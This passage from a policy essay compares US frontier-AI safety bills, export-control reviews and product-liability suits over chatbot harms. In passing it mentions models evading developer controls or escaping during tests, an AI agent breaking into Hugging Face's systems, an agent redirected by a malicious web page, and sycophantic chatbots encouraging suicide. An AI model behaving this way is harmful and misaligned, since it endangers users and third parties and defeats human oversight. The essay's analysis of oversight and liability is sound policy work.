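Anthropic's own draft leaked the same month. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Imminence is a demanding requirement because an official might find it hard to show that any particular attack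 was near, even though a model that could help someone make a pathogen is dangerous from the day it is released.

### What the administration already does

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that Anthropic's draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model. Although the country had no licensing law, the administration had found other ways to intervene.

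Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, as a voluntary framework for national security assessments that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. But Mills also reports that in the same month the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect make the administration's current approach official. The SI Force, a White House body, has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

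Export control is a strange basis for safety review because it is meant to keep goods and know-how from certain foreigners, and it gives officials no obvious standard for deciding whether a model is safe for Americans. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first making a general rule, and the export statute exempts most such decisions from the usual court review. A licensing act with published criteria and a right to appeal would therefore limit the government as well as developers.

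### The three bills compared

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What standard applies | Approval for each advanced model | No binding federal safety standards | Safety standards set by the government |
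| Who can stop a release | The regulator, by withholding approval | The government, by blocking a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary, who can also order emergency halts |
| Internal use | Approval is tied to release | The July version covered companies from the start of training | Tests come before internal deployment as well |
| Stage reached | Announced 3 December | Summary published 19 November | Draft text published 2 December |

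Which companies count as frontier developers is clearest in the July version of FRONTIER. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The example model with 200 billion parameters, which is over the European line at about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, would fall outside the American bill. To reach the American line, the same model would need

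10^26 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^11) ≈ 8.3 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 83 trillion. Later substantial changes counted towards the total. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations at first and 2 × 10^25 more to improve the model would therefore be covered.

The July bill also sorted developers into tiers, with heavier duties for those that spent more on AI development. It counted spending over 36 months and included affiliated companies, so a developer could not avoid the heavier duties by splitting into subsidiaries. The June draft had used revenue, which is a poor guide to danger because a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale may have a very capable model but hardly any revenue.

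Penalties rose from $1 million per violation in the June draft to $10 million per day in the July bill. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, and the July bill's fine would reach that amount after 150 days. The SAFE AI Act combines civil penalties with liability for unintended actions that a model takes against third parties. Under MONITOR, the threat of losing or not getting approval may matter more than any fine, since a few weeks' delay can be very expensive for a company whose competitors are already selling their models.

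### What the bills take from product safety

MONITOR is the closest to ordinary product law, since it combines approval before sale with outside certifiers, called independent verification organisations. FRONTIER keeps the outside checks, the incident reports and something like a recall power, but has no federal standard for a product to meet. In the infusion pump example, an inspector would check that the maker follows its own safety plan, but no official document would set how accurate the flow must be. This kind of inspection can catch a careless company, but it does less about a company that carefully follows a weak plan.

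Leaving the standard out makes some sense, because the EU's timetable suffered badly when its standards came late. The SAFE AI Act risks a similar delay, because the models it covers must meet standards that the government has yet to write.

The government rarely places evaluators inside companies that make consumer products, but it does station inspectors in some industries. Federal inspectors must be present when American slaughterhouses kill cattle, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. In both industries, the government decided that it could not learn enough from the finished product. Inspecting only finished frontier models would have the same limitation, because some of the worst outcomes, such as an escape during a test, can happen before a model is finished.

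### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

One power in the SAFE AI Act has no real precedent in product safety. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. CAISI could also require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Together, these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

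The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, but it can't limit how fast a company improves at chemistry. The Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for opioids, but these limit the amount of a known product. A nuclear licence sets a reactor's maximum power, and the owner needs permission to raise it. The closest precedent for the SAFE AI Act is probably from research policy. From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make flu and some other viruses more dangerous. That pause applied only to government funding, whereas the SAFE AI Act would bind private companies spending their own money.

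The demand for such a power came partly from the industry. Congressman Whitesides's office cites *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems carry out AI research on their own. The Act would only measure the trend, but a regulator would need such measurements to set a sensible limit.

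Inputs are easier to limit than capabilities because a regulator can count chips and operations. But a cap on training computation does not limit gains from better methods. If CAISI let a developer's training computation double each year, and better methods tripled what each operation achieved over the same period, the developer's effective computation would grow by a factor of 2 × 3 = 6 each year. AI systems that do research are likely to increase these gains, so CAISI would probably also have to limit the computation used for research experiments or the share of the research that AI does.

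A limit on capabilities would address the actual concern but is harder to enforce. Developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, when it is too late to prevent the growth in capabilities, though the regulator could still forbid them to use the model. A company close to its limit would also have a reason to test its model badly. On-site government evaluators would help because they could run the tests themselves.

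### Case D: the violent attack

The American bills deal with Case D about as poorly as the EU's Act does. Their sponsors wrote them for catastrophes, and the shooting at Florida State University killed two people. California's laws set the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, and Anthropic's draft follows them on this point.

Under MONITOR, a regulator would have to refuse approval to a general chatbot because it can discuss guns and crowded buildings, which seems very unlikely. FRONTIER's verifiers could check whether the developer follows its own policy on violent requests, if it has one and the policy is part of the plan they examine. Unlike the state laws, the June draft did not require deaths or injuries to come from a single incident, so a regulator could at least have argued that many small attacks with help from the same model add up to a catastrophe.

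The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers unintended actions that a model takes against third parties. It fits the break-in in Case B well because the model itself acts, whereas the model in Case D only answers the gunman's questions. The rule might cover an agent that ordered the weapon for him. CAISI could also write a standard requiring chatbots to refuse to help plan violence, though it would be as hard to apply as a similar European rule.

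### Case F: research that runs itself

MONITOR requires approval for release, so a developer would never need approval for models it uses only for its own research. The developer could build several generations of models before submitting one, and the regulator would then review that model without having seen the development that led to it.

FRONTIER does somewhat better, at least if the revision keeps the July definitions. Under those, a company became a frontier developer as soon as it began to train a model above the threshold, even if it did not plan to release the model. Auditors could then notice and report that AI systems were doing most of the research. But without a binding federal standard, it isn't clear what rule the developer would have broken. The lack of whistleblower protection also matters most in this case, because employees may be the only people who know.

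The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals with Case F directly. Evaluators would test models before internal deployment, and CAISI could limit growth and require human oversight. But a laboratory that automates its research may deploy slightly improved models internally every few days. If each one counts as a new deployment, the evaluators will never finish, and if only major versions count, models could change a great deal between tests. "Meaningful" oversight will also need a definition, since a researcher who approves a thousand code changes a day oversees them only formally.

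### Capacity, private verifiers and large firms

All of this depends on having enough qualified staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, objects that the July bill gave nearly all its tasks to a new Under Secretary of Commerce but had no section establishing the office, and lacked the funding and special hiring powers that the June draft would have given CAISI. The bill did not mention CAISI, which had just lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. Even $100 million a year is small next to the FDA's budget of roughly $7 billion, though the FDA supervises thousands of companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar blueprint, argues that a requirement to test before release is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows.

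Industry fees, which drug law already uses, could be a partial remedy. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, and reviews have become much faster. Frontier developers are few and very well funded, so a similar fee could pay for a serious testing staff with little effect on the price of a chatbot.

Supporters of FRONTIER would rather rely on private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this approach, argues in a press release on Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology, but competing verifiers who answer for real-world results could. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, fears that audits would expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner.

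A more serious worry is that verifiers may be lenient with the companies that pay them. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, kept approving the company's quality system after pre-announced visits. Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This rules out paying for a favourable result, but an evaluator would still know that an unhappy client can hire someone else next year. A regulator could avoid most of the problem by assigning the verifiers and collecting their fees itself.

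The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether a new market of private verifiers is necessary. There are only about five frontier laboratories, and the institute suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent. This seems right for now. Private verifiers make more sense for thousands of pump makers than for five companies, unless the government can't hire the testers. Hiring may be the deciding factor, since verifiers can pay salaries that a federal agency usually can't.

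Rules of this kind can also protect the largest firms, which already have lawyers and safety teams. The sponsors respond that small companies would be exempt, and Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* argues that a threshold based on AI spending spares smaller innovators the red tape. The exemption addresses the problem for a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model, but less well for a company about to cross the threshold, which would have to pay for its first audit, or under MONITOR win its first approval, just as it starts to compete with firms that have been through the process several times.

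### Whether any of it would come in time

In another press release on Capitol Releases, Trahan said of the July bill, "We're in a race against the clock right now." Schiff made a similar case in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), comparing the situation to social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves. He also wants the law to require independent monitors inside every AI company.

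The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, but much of it would be slow to take effect. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to apply, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. The sponsors reply in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs describes the emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and says the bill can adapt as the technology changes. Beyer wants Congress to act swiftly but also to "get it right", and was still asking experts for comments in November. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules gives some support to his caution.

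The emergency power is a limited stopgap because the Secretary must know that a model is dangerous before using it, and the evaluators who would find this out would mostly start work later. The government could shorten that delay by placing evaluators in the companies before writing the full standards.

The end of the current Congress in early January 2027 will cause further delay, because bills that have not passed by then lapse. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which should help proposals whose sponsors are nearly all Democrats. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If Congress started over on the SAFE AI Act and the president signed it in July 2027, most of it would apply from January 2029.

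## Product liability for harm done by AI

Until Congress passes one of these bills, the main legal check on frontier developers in the United States is tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone wrongs them. It needs no new statute or agency, and courts can apply it to products that nobody had imagined when its rules took shape. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects it to remain the main check until stronger pre-release rules take effect.

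Product liability is the branch of tort law that deals with dangerous goods. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, shows how new technologies drove its growth. In the 19th century, people could usually sue only a seller with whom they had a contract. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let the owner of a defective car sue its manufacturer, and injured pedestrians could later do the same. Mass production led courts to adopt strict liability by the 1960s. Sharkey sees AI as the next step in this development.

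### Three kinds of defect

A plaintiff must show that the product was defective. A clinic's chatbot that told a caller to take twice the safe dose could be defective in any of three ways.

- **Manufacturing defect.** The item departs from its own blueprint, like a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. The chatbot would have this defect if the company normally includes a filter that checks doses, and the clinic's copy went out without it.
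- **Design defect.** The blueprint itself is dangerous. Perhaps every copy of the chatbot recalls doses from its training and never consults a drug database.
- **Failure to warn.** The company knew, or should have known, that the chatbot gets doses wrong, and didn't tell the clinic.

Software copies are normally exact, so nearly all suits over AI are about design or warnings. In a real suit similar to the clinic example, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

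Courts use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, which courts often judge by comparison with a safer design the company could have used. Sharkey reports that most American courts now use some form of the risk-utility test for designs and judge warnings by whether they were reasonable.

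California's version matters most because the largest group of ChatGPT suits is there. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff in California can win under either test. Once she shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Shifting the burden of proof helps plaintiffs a great deal when the company holds all the test results.

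The consumer-expectation test works for blatant failures, since no parent expects a homework helper to encourage a child's suicide, but it works badly for an agent with access to a company's servers, because ordinary people have no idea how safe one should be. Under the risk-utility test, the safer design is often easy to name: an age check, a rule that ends certain conversations, or an older, less sycophantic model. The developer can reply that the safer design also does harm if a chatbot that ends the conversation leaves a desperate person with nobody to talk to. A jury would have to weigh the harms of the two designs against each other.

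### Negligence and strict liability in numbers

Suppose a chatbot causes ten deaths a year, and courts award $10 million for each. For $20 million a year, the company could add a system that recognises a user in crisis and brings in a trained person, which would prevent six of the deaths. American courts often compare the two sides like this:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

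Here the precaution costs $20 million and prevents an expected $60 million of harm, so a company that doesn't take it is negligent. Its design would probably also fail the risk-utility test.

A negligence rule makes the company pay only for the six deaths that its carelessness caused, while pure strict liability makes it pay for every death the chatbot causes.

| Yearly cost to the company | Negligence | Strict liability |
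|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | $60 million | $100 million |
| With the safeguard | $20 million | $20 million + $40 million = $60 million |

The safeguard saves the company $40 million under either rule, so both rules give the company the same reason to be careful. They differ in who bears the loss from the four deaths that the safeguard can't prevent. Under negligence the families do, and under strict liability the company does.

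Strict liability can also determine whether the company offers the chatbot at all. If the chatbot earns $50 million a year before these costs, the company still makes $30 million under negligence but loses $10 million under strict liability, and will probably shut it down. That is the right result if the earnings reflect all the good that the chatbot does. If it also does $30 million of good that nobody pays for, such as keeping lonely people company, then shutting it down costs society $20 million a year. One of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence is that it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer.

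In design cases, strict liability and negligence differ less than their names suggest. Under the risk-utility test, courts weigh much the same factors as in negligence, but they assess the product rather than the people who made it. A plaintiff can therefore win without finding out what the engineers knew, which is useful when the engineers work in secret. New Jersey's chatbot bill goes further than the law in most states because it would impose liability regardless of how much care was taken.

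### Case A: the suits over suicides

In *Garcia*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI also argued that strict product liability covers tangible goods and not software. The judge rejected this argument on 21 May 2025, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes, but she treated the app as a product only for claims that arose from its defects, such as a missing age check, and not from the ideas or expressions in it.

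The line between design and expression is clear for an age check but much less clear for a chatbot's habit of agreeing with whatever a user says. The habit comes from training, which is part of the design, but it appears only in the chatbot's words. If courts count it as expression, the most serious complaints about chatbots fall outside product law. No higher court has decided the question. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the judge in *Garcia* refused to certify an immediate appeal, and the parties then settled.

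*Raine* is now the better-known test. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* recounts their allegations that ChatGPT advised him on methods of suicide and offered to help with a note. OpenAI answered that he had misused the product in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Both accounts could be true. A jury might see the warnings as evidence of care, or as evidence that the system had detected the danger and continued the conversation anyway.

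Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative" (Fortune, 2025). If the plaintiffs can produce those warnings, the documents will help them prove negligence and perhaps win punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish the defendant.

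In early 2026, a San Francisco court brought the California cases together under one judge. The National Law Review counts 12, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13, including *Raine*. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) left one more case for the coordinating judge to consider, which may explain the difference. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July, that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could take years.

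One of the newest suits tests the limits of the design argument. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died after conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father says the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental illness and the chatbot raised these subjects unprompted. A filter for crisis language might have missed much of this. The family's stronger argument may be that a company shouldn't offer such conversations to children.

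Two other suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut after months of conversations in which, according to the complaints, ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Adams's estate is suing in state court and Soelberg's in federal court. The complaint for Adams calls her "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT" (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). She is in the same position as the pedestrian after *MacPherson*, since she had accepted no terms of use and could not have seen an on-screen warning.

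OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the one in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 (Daily Journal, 2026) and, according to Courthouse News, accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law. He ruled on whether two courts could hear overlapping cases and did not decide whether ChatGPT is defective.

No chatbot injury suit had reached a verdict by the first week of December 2026. Courts have so far ruled only on which claims may go ahead, and where. The most similar verdicts came in March, when juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

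### The states' suits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In its 83-page complaint, the state calls ChatGPT a dangerous product and seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). In September, the state's attorney general asked a judge to halt the development of new OpenAI models until the company added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Product liability cases normally end in payment for past injuries, so this request is closer to the licensing bills in Congress than to a damages claim.

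Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, find that the suits mainly accuse the company of deceiving people with unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states point to the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and to OpenAI's broken pledge of computing power for safety research.

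A state can prove that a company misled parents without having to prove what caused a particular child's suicide, which is harder. But the remedy is weak, because the company can correct the misleading claim without changing the model.

The October suits also touch on Case B. They cite OpenAI's admissions about the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa brings a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. A state can bring such a count even if the hacked company would rather not sue.

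### Case D: what OpenAI could have foreseen

The people suing over the shooting at Florida State University include a widow and a survivor. *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (DeBois, 2026) describes the survivor as a Pennsylvania woman injured in the attack. She is suing OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

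OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product, and also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is serious because negligence law seldom holds a company responsible for a stranger's crime unless the crime was foreseeable.

The dispute is over how much the company had to foresee. OpenAI focuses on whether it could have foreseen this particular man's plan. The plaintiffs can argue that foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough, as it often is when a landlord leaves a lock broken in a building with a history of burglaries. OpenAI's own rules forbid using ChatGPT to plan violence, so the company clearly saw that someone might try. Much will depend on the chat logs, because a man who describes an attack gives far more warning than one who asks about ammunition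 and, days later, about opening hours.

Even if the chat logs are damning, a court must decide whether a company knows what its computers have processed. A therapist who hears a threat knows about it, but a company may not know about a threat in a chat that no employee has read. Still, a company that can scan every message for signs of danger has less of an excuse than a telephone company. The question will come up again in a North Carolina case. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the plaintiff says that ChatGPT wrote a "personalized plan" to help a woman murder her husband.

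Foreseeability is much easier to show once somebody has warned the company. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The company had suspended his account the day before. The judge ordered it to keep the account blocked and hand over the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The victims in Florida could not have done the same as she did, because they didn't know they were in danger.

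The plaintiffs also have to show that ChatGPT's help made a difference. If the gunman could easily have found the same facts with a search engine, OpenAI can argue that the attack would have happened anyway.

### Europe's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and settles the question argued in *Garcia* by defining software as a product, whether a company sells a copy or runs it on its own servers. The main exception is free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

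Liability under the Directive is strict, so the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm, which would help some of the surviving ChatGPT plaintiffs if they lived in Europe.

The rules on evidence may matter more than the definition of a product. A court can order the company to disclose documents, and must presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the plaintiff may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely. A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, so private plaintiffs could use a breach of the AI Act's high-risk rules to establish a defect.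 Postponing those rules therefore weakens the Directive too.

A company remains liable for defects that appear after sale as long as it controls the product, for example through updates. It can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. The defence may be especially important for frontier models, because developers are often surprised by what their models can do.

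The Directive also doesn't fully settle whether bad advice can make a chatbot a defective product. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, say that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. OpenAI could make the same argument if its chatbot gave someone the wrong dose of a painkiller. The better answer is probably that the software produced the advice and was itself unsafe, whereas the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake. European courts have not yet decided this question.

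The Directive helps in test case A and gives the victims in D a possible claim. The hacked company in B cannot use it, because only natural persons can claim. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make negligence claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Three American proposals

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products throughout the United States. It would let victims and state attorneys general sue developers under federal law for defective design, failure to warn or breach of an express promise. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it.

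The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, covers only the most capable models. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless the developer proves that someone else substantially altered the model and so caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning, meaning further training for a particular use, doesn't count as substantial alteration. Every company in the supply chain whose conduct helped to cause the harm is liable for all of it, so the victim can collect the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

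Under the model bill, large developers also couldn't require the clinic to cover their legal costs, and users couldn't sign away their rights in the terms of service. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether people could actually have stopped it in time, how well the company secured it, and how thoroughly and independently the company tested it before release.

The SAFE AI Act's rule on unintended actions is based on the model's conduct, so the victim might not have to argue about what counts as a defect. Oddly, the rule would not cover a developer that meant its model to do something harmful, and the victim would have to rely on ordinary law about intentional wrongs.

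### Harm larger than the company

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm only up to what the company can pay. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. To society it is worth

$10 trillion × 1/10,000 = $1 billion.

A developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than $1 trillion, however large the damages. To that developer the safeguard is worth

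$1 trillion × 1/10,000 = $100 million.

If the safeguard costs $300 million, the developer skips it, and society loses $700 million in expected value. A start-up worth $10 billion would pay no more than $1 million for the same safeguard. Liability therefore deters small developers of dangerous models least, whereas the American bills set their thresholds to target large developers. Insurance can't close the gap, because no insurer could pay $10 trillion either.

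Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has the most developed proposal for using liability to deter AI catastrophes too large for a developer to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues for strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI. When a failure that could have caused a catastrophe causes a smaller accident instead, the developer would pay damages that also reflect the risk of the catastrophe.

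In the example, the developer ignores $9 trillion of the possible harm, which at 1 in 10,000 comes to $900 million. Suppose that the flaw also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident, and the safeguard prevents both. Punitive damages of

$900 million ÷ 1/10 = $9 billion

after the minor accident would restore the full incentive. The developer would then expect to lose $1 billion without the safeguard, and would gladly pay $300 million for it.

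Weil's proposal is clever, and it gives companies a reason to take near misses seriously. But it works only if minor accidents are much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of a minor accident were 1 in 2,000, the award would have to be $1.8 trillion, more than the company is worth. The jury would also need an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. And in 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's loss will seldom be constitutional. If the minor accident did $50 million of damage, a $9 billion award would be 180 times that. The proposal would therefore need the Court to allow larger punitive awards, as well as help from legislatures.

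### When an agent does the damage

Harm done by an AI agent can involve a longer chain of events than harm done by a chatbot, whose victims can point to a conversation. Suppose a travel firm's booking agent runs on one company's model and uses another company's payment software. It reads a malicious web page and sends a customer's money to a thief. Each company can blame the others, and all of them can say that nobody foresaw what the agent would do.

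Existing law has some answers on liability for harm done by AI. Sharkey points to a Supreme Court case in which a manufacturer that sold bare turbines could be liable for failing to warn of the danger from asbestos parts that others added. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from defending themselves on the ground that an AI acted autonomously, and the Future of Life Institute's bill would do the same. Even without that defence, a plaintiff claiming negligence must still prove that someone was careless.

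Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule. If a model does something that closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly performs less safely than people may legitimately expect, the case would reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Lawyers reason similarly about exploding bottles, because bottles seldom explode unless someone has made a mistake.

This suits Case B well. The hacked company knows whose model broke in, and the developer can afford to pay. Product liability is a poorer fit, partly because the victim may have lost only money, which product law often leaves to other rules. Ramakrishnan would extend negligence to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves like a serious human wrongdoer, and a model that breaks into a company's systems is a very clear example. The company would still need the developer's logs to prove its case. The Future of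 Life Institute's bill would require developers to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and would let a court infer that any missing records would have counted against the developer.

### Whether liability makes companies look for danger

Sharkey and Ramakrishnan disagree about how lawsuits affect knowledge. Sharkey argues that they reveal risks. For example, the FDA approves a drug on limited evidence, lawsuits reveal side effects, and the manufacturer returns to the regulator with better data. As long as few rules apply to AI before release, she thinks product liability could supply some of the missing information.

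Ramakrishnan fears that liability could discourage developers from studying new dangers, because the research creates documents that a plaintiff can later show to a jury, while a developer that never looks can say that nobody knew. Society depends heavily on frontier developers to discover these risks, so he considers liability on its own "in certain respects perverse".

Both are probably right about their own examples. Drug companies can't choose to remain ignorant of their products' risks, because federal law makes them run trials and track side effects, and lawsuits give them another reason to comply. American AI developers have few such duties. Courts could reduce the problem by treating a failure to test as evidence of a defect, as the Future of Life Institute's bill would, but a company could still run only the expected tests. This supports Ramakrishnan's conclusion that government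 or neutral experts should check whether developers investigate their risks properly. Such checks are most needed in Case F, because automated research may injure nobody for years, leaving no one to sue.

### Fear of lawsuits

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, worries more that companies may hold back useful products, or make them refuse too many requests, if every unusual harm can lead to a trial. Judges and juries see the person a chatbot harmed but rarely the many people it helped. In 2025 Ball proposed that government-licensed private bodies certify developers who volunteer. In return, those developers would be protected from tort suits over what customers do with their models.

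Strict liability tends to discourage products that also benefit people who never pay for them, as happened with vaccines. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market and caused shortages. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without a finding of fault.

So far, there is little sign that liability is paralysing frontier developers. OpenAI has kept releasing models even as lawsuits against it have multiplied. Paralysis seems likelier among deployers such as the clinic, which can't inspect the model but might have to pay for its mistakes.

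Ball's shield would also remove pressure from developers, and in Case D it could leave the victims with nobody to sue except the gunman. Under existing law, makers of medical devices that pass the FDA's strictest review are immune from most state injury suits, but makers of brand-name drugs are not. The immunity is controversial even for devices, though a regulator has at least examined each design in detail. FRONTIER's private verifiers would have no binding federal standard to apply, so they could not offer anything comparable in exchange for the right to sue.

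## Broadcasting rules and the limits set by free speech

Product liability doesn't help in Case E, the politically slanted assistant, because the slant injures no particular person. Broadcasting law has dealt with a similar worry for about a century, because a few station owners could also tilt public debate without lying.

### A frequency in return for duties

Two radio stations that use the same frequency in the same town drown each other out. Nobody in the United States could prevent this effectively until Congress created a licensing agency in 1927, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced in 1934. A station got exclusive use of a frequency for a few years, and in return it had to serve the public interest. The regulator could attach conditions to the licence and refuse to renew it.

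The best-known condition was the fairness doctrine, which the FCC set out in 1949. Stations had to cover controversial public issues and air opposing views on them, at their own expense if no sponsor would pay. In 1967 the FCC added specific rules on personal attacks and political endorsements. A station that attacked someone's character during a discussion of a controversial public issue had a week to send that person a tape or transcript and offer time for a reply. A station that endorsed a candidate had 24 hours to notify the candidate's rivals and offer them time to reply.

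The doctrine reached the courts because of a 15-minute broadcast in November 1964. A small Pennsylvania station carried a talk by the Reverend Billy James Hargis, who accused the journalist Fred Cook of working for a Communist-affiliated publication and of writing a book to "smear and destroy" Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican candidate for president. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered it to give him the time whether or not he could pay.

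In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), all eight participating US Supreme Court justices sided with the FCC. Their argument starts from the scarcity of broadcast frequencies. If 100 people want to broadcast and there are 10 frequencies, the government has to turn 90 away. The 10 who get a licence have no better constitutional claim to speak than the other 90, so the government may require them to share the frequency and act as trustees for the community. The justices held that listeners' rights outweigh the broadcaster's in this medium.

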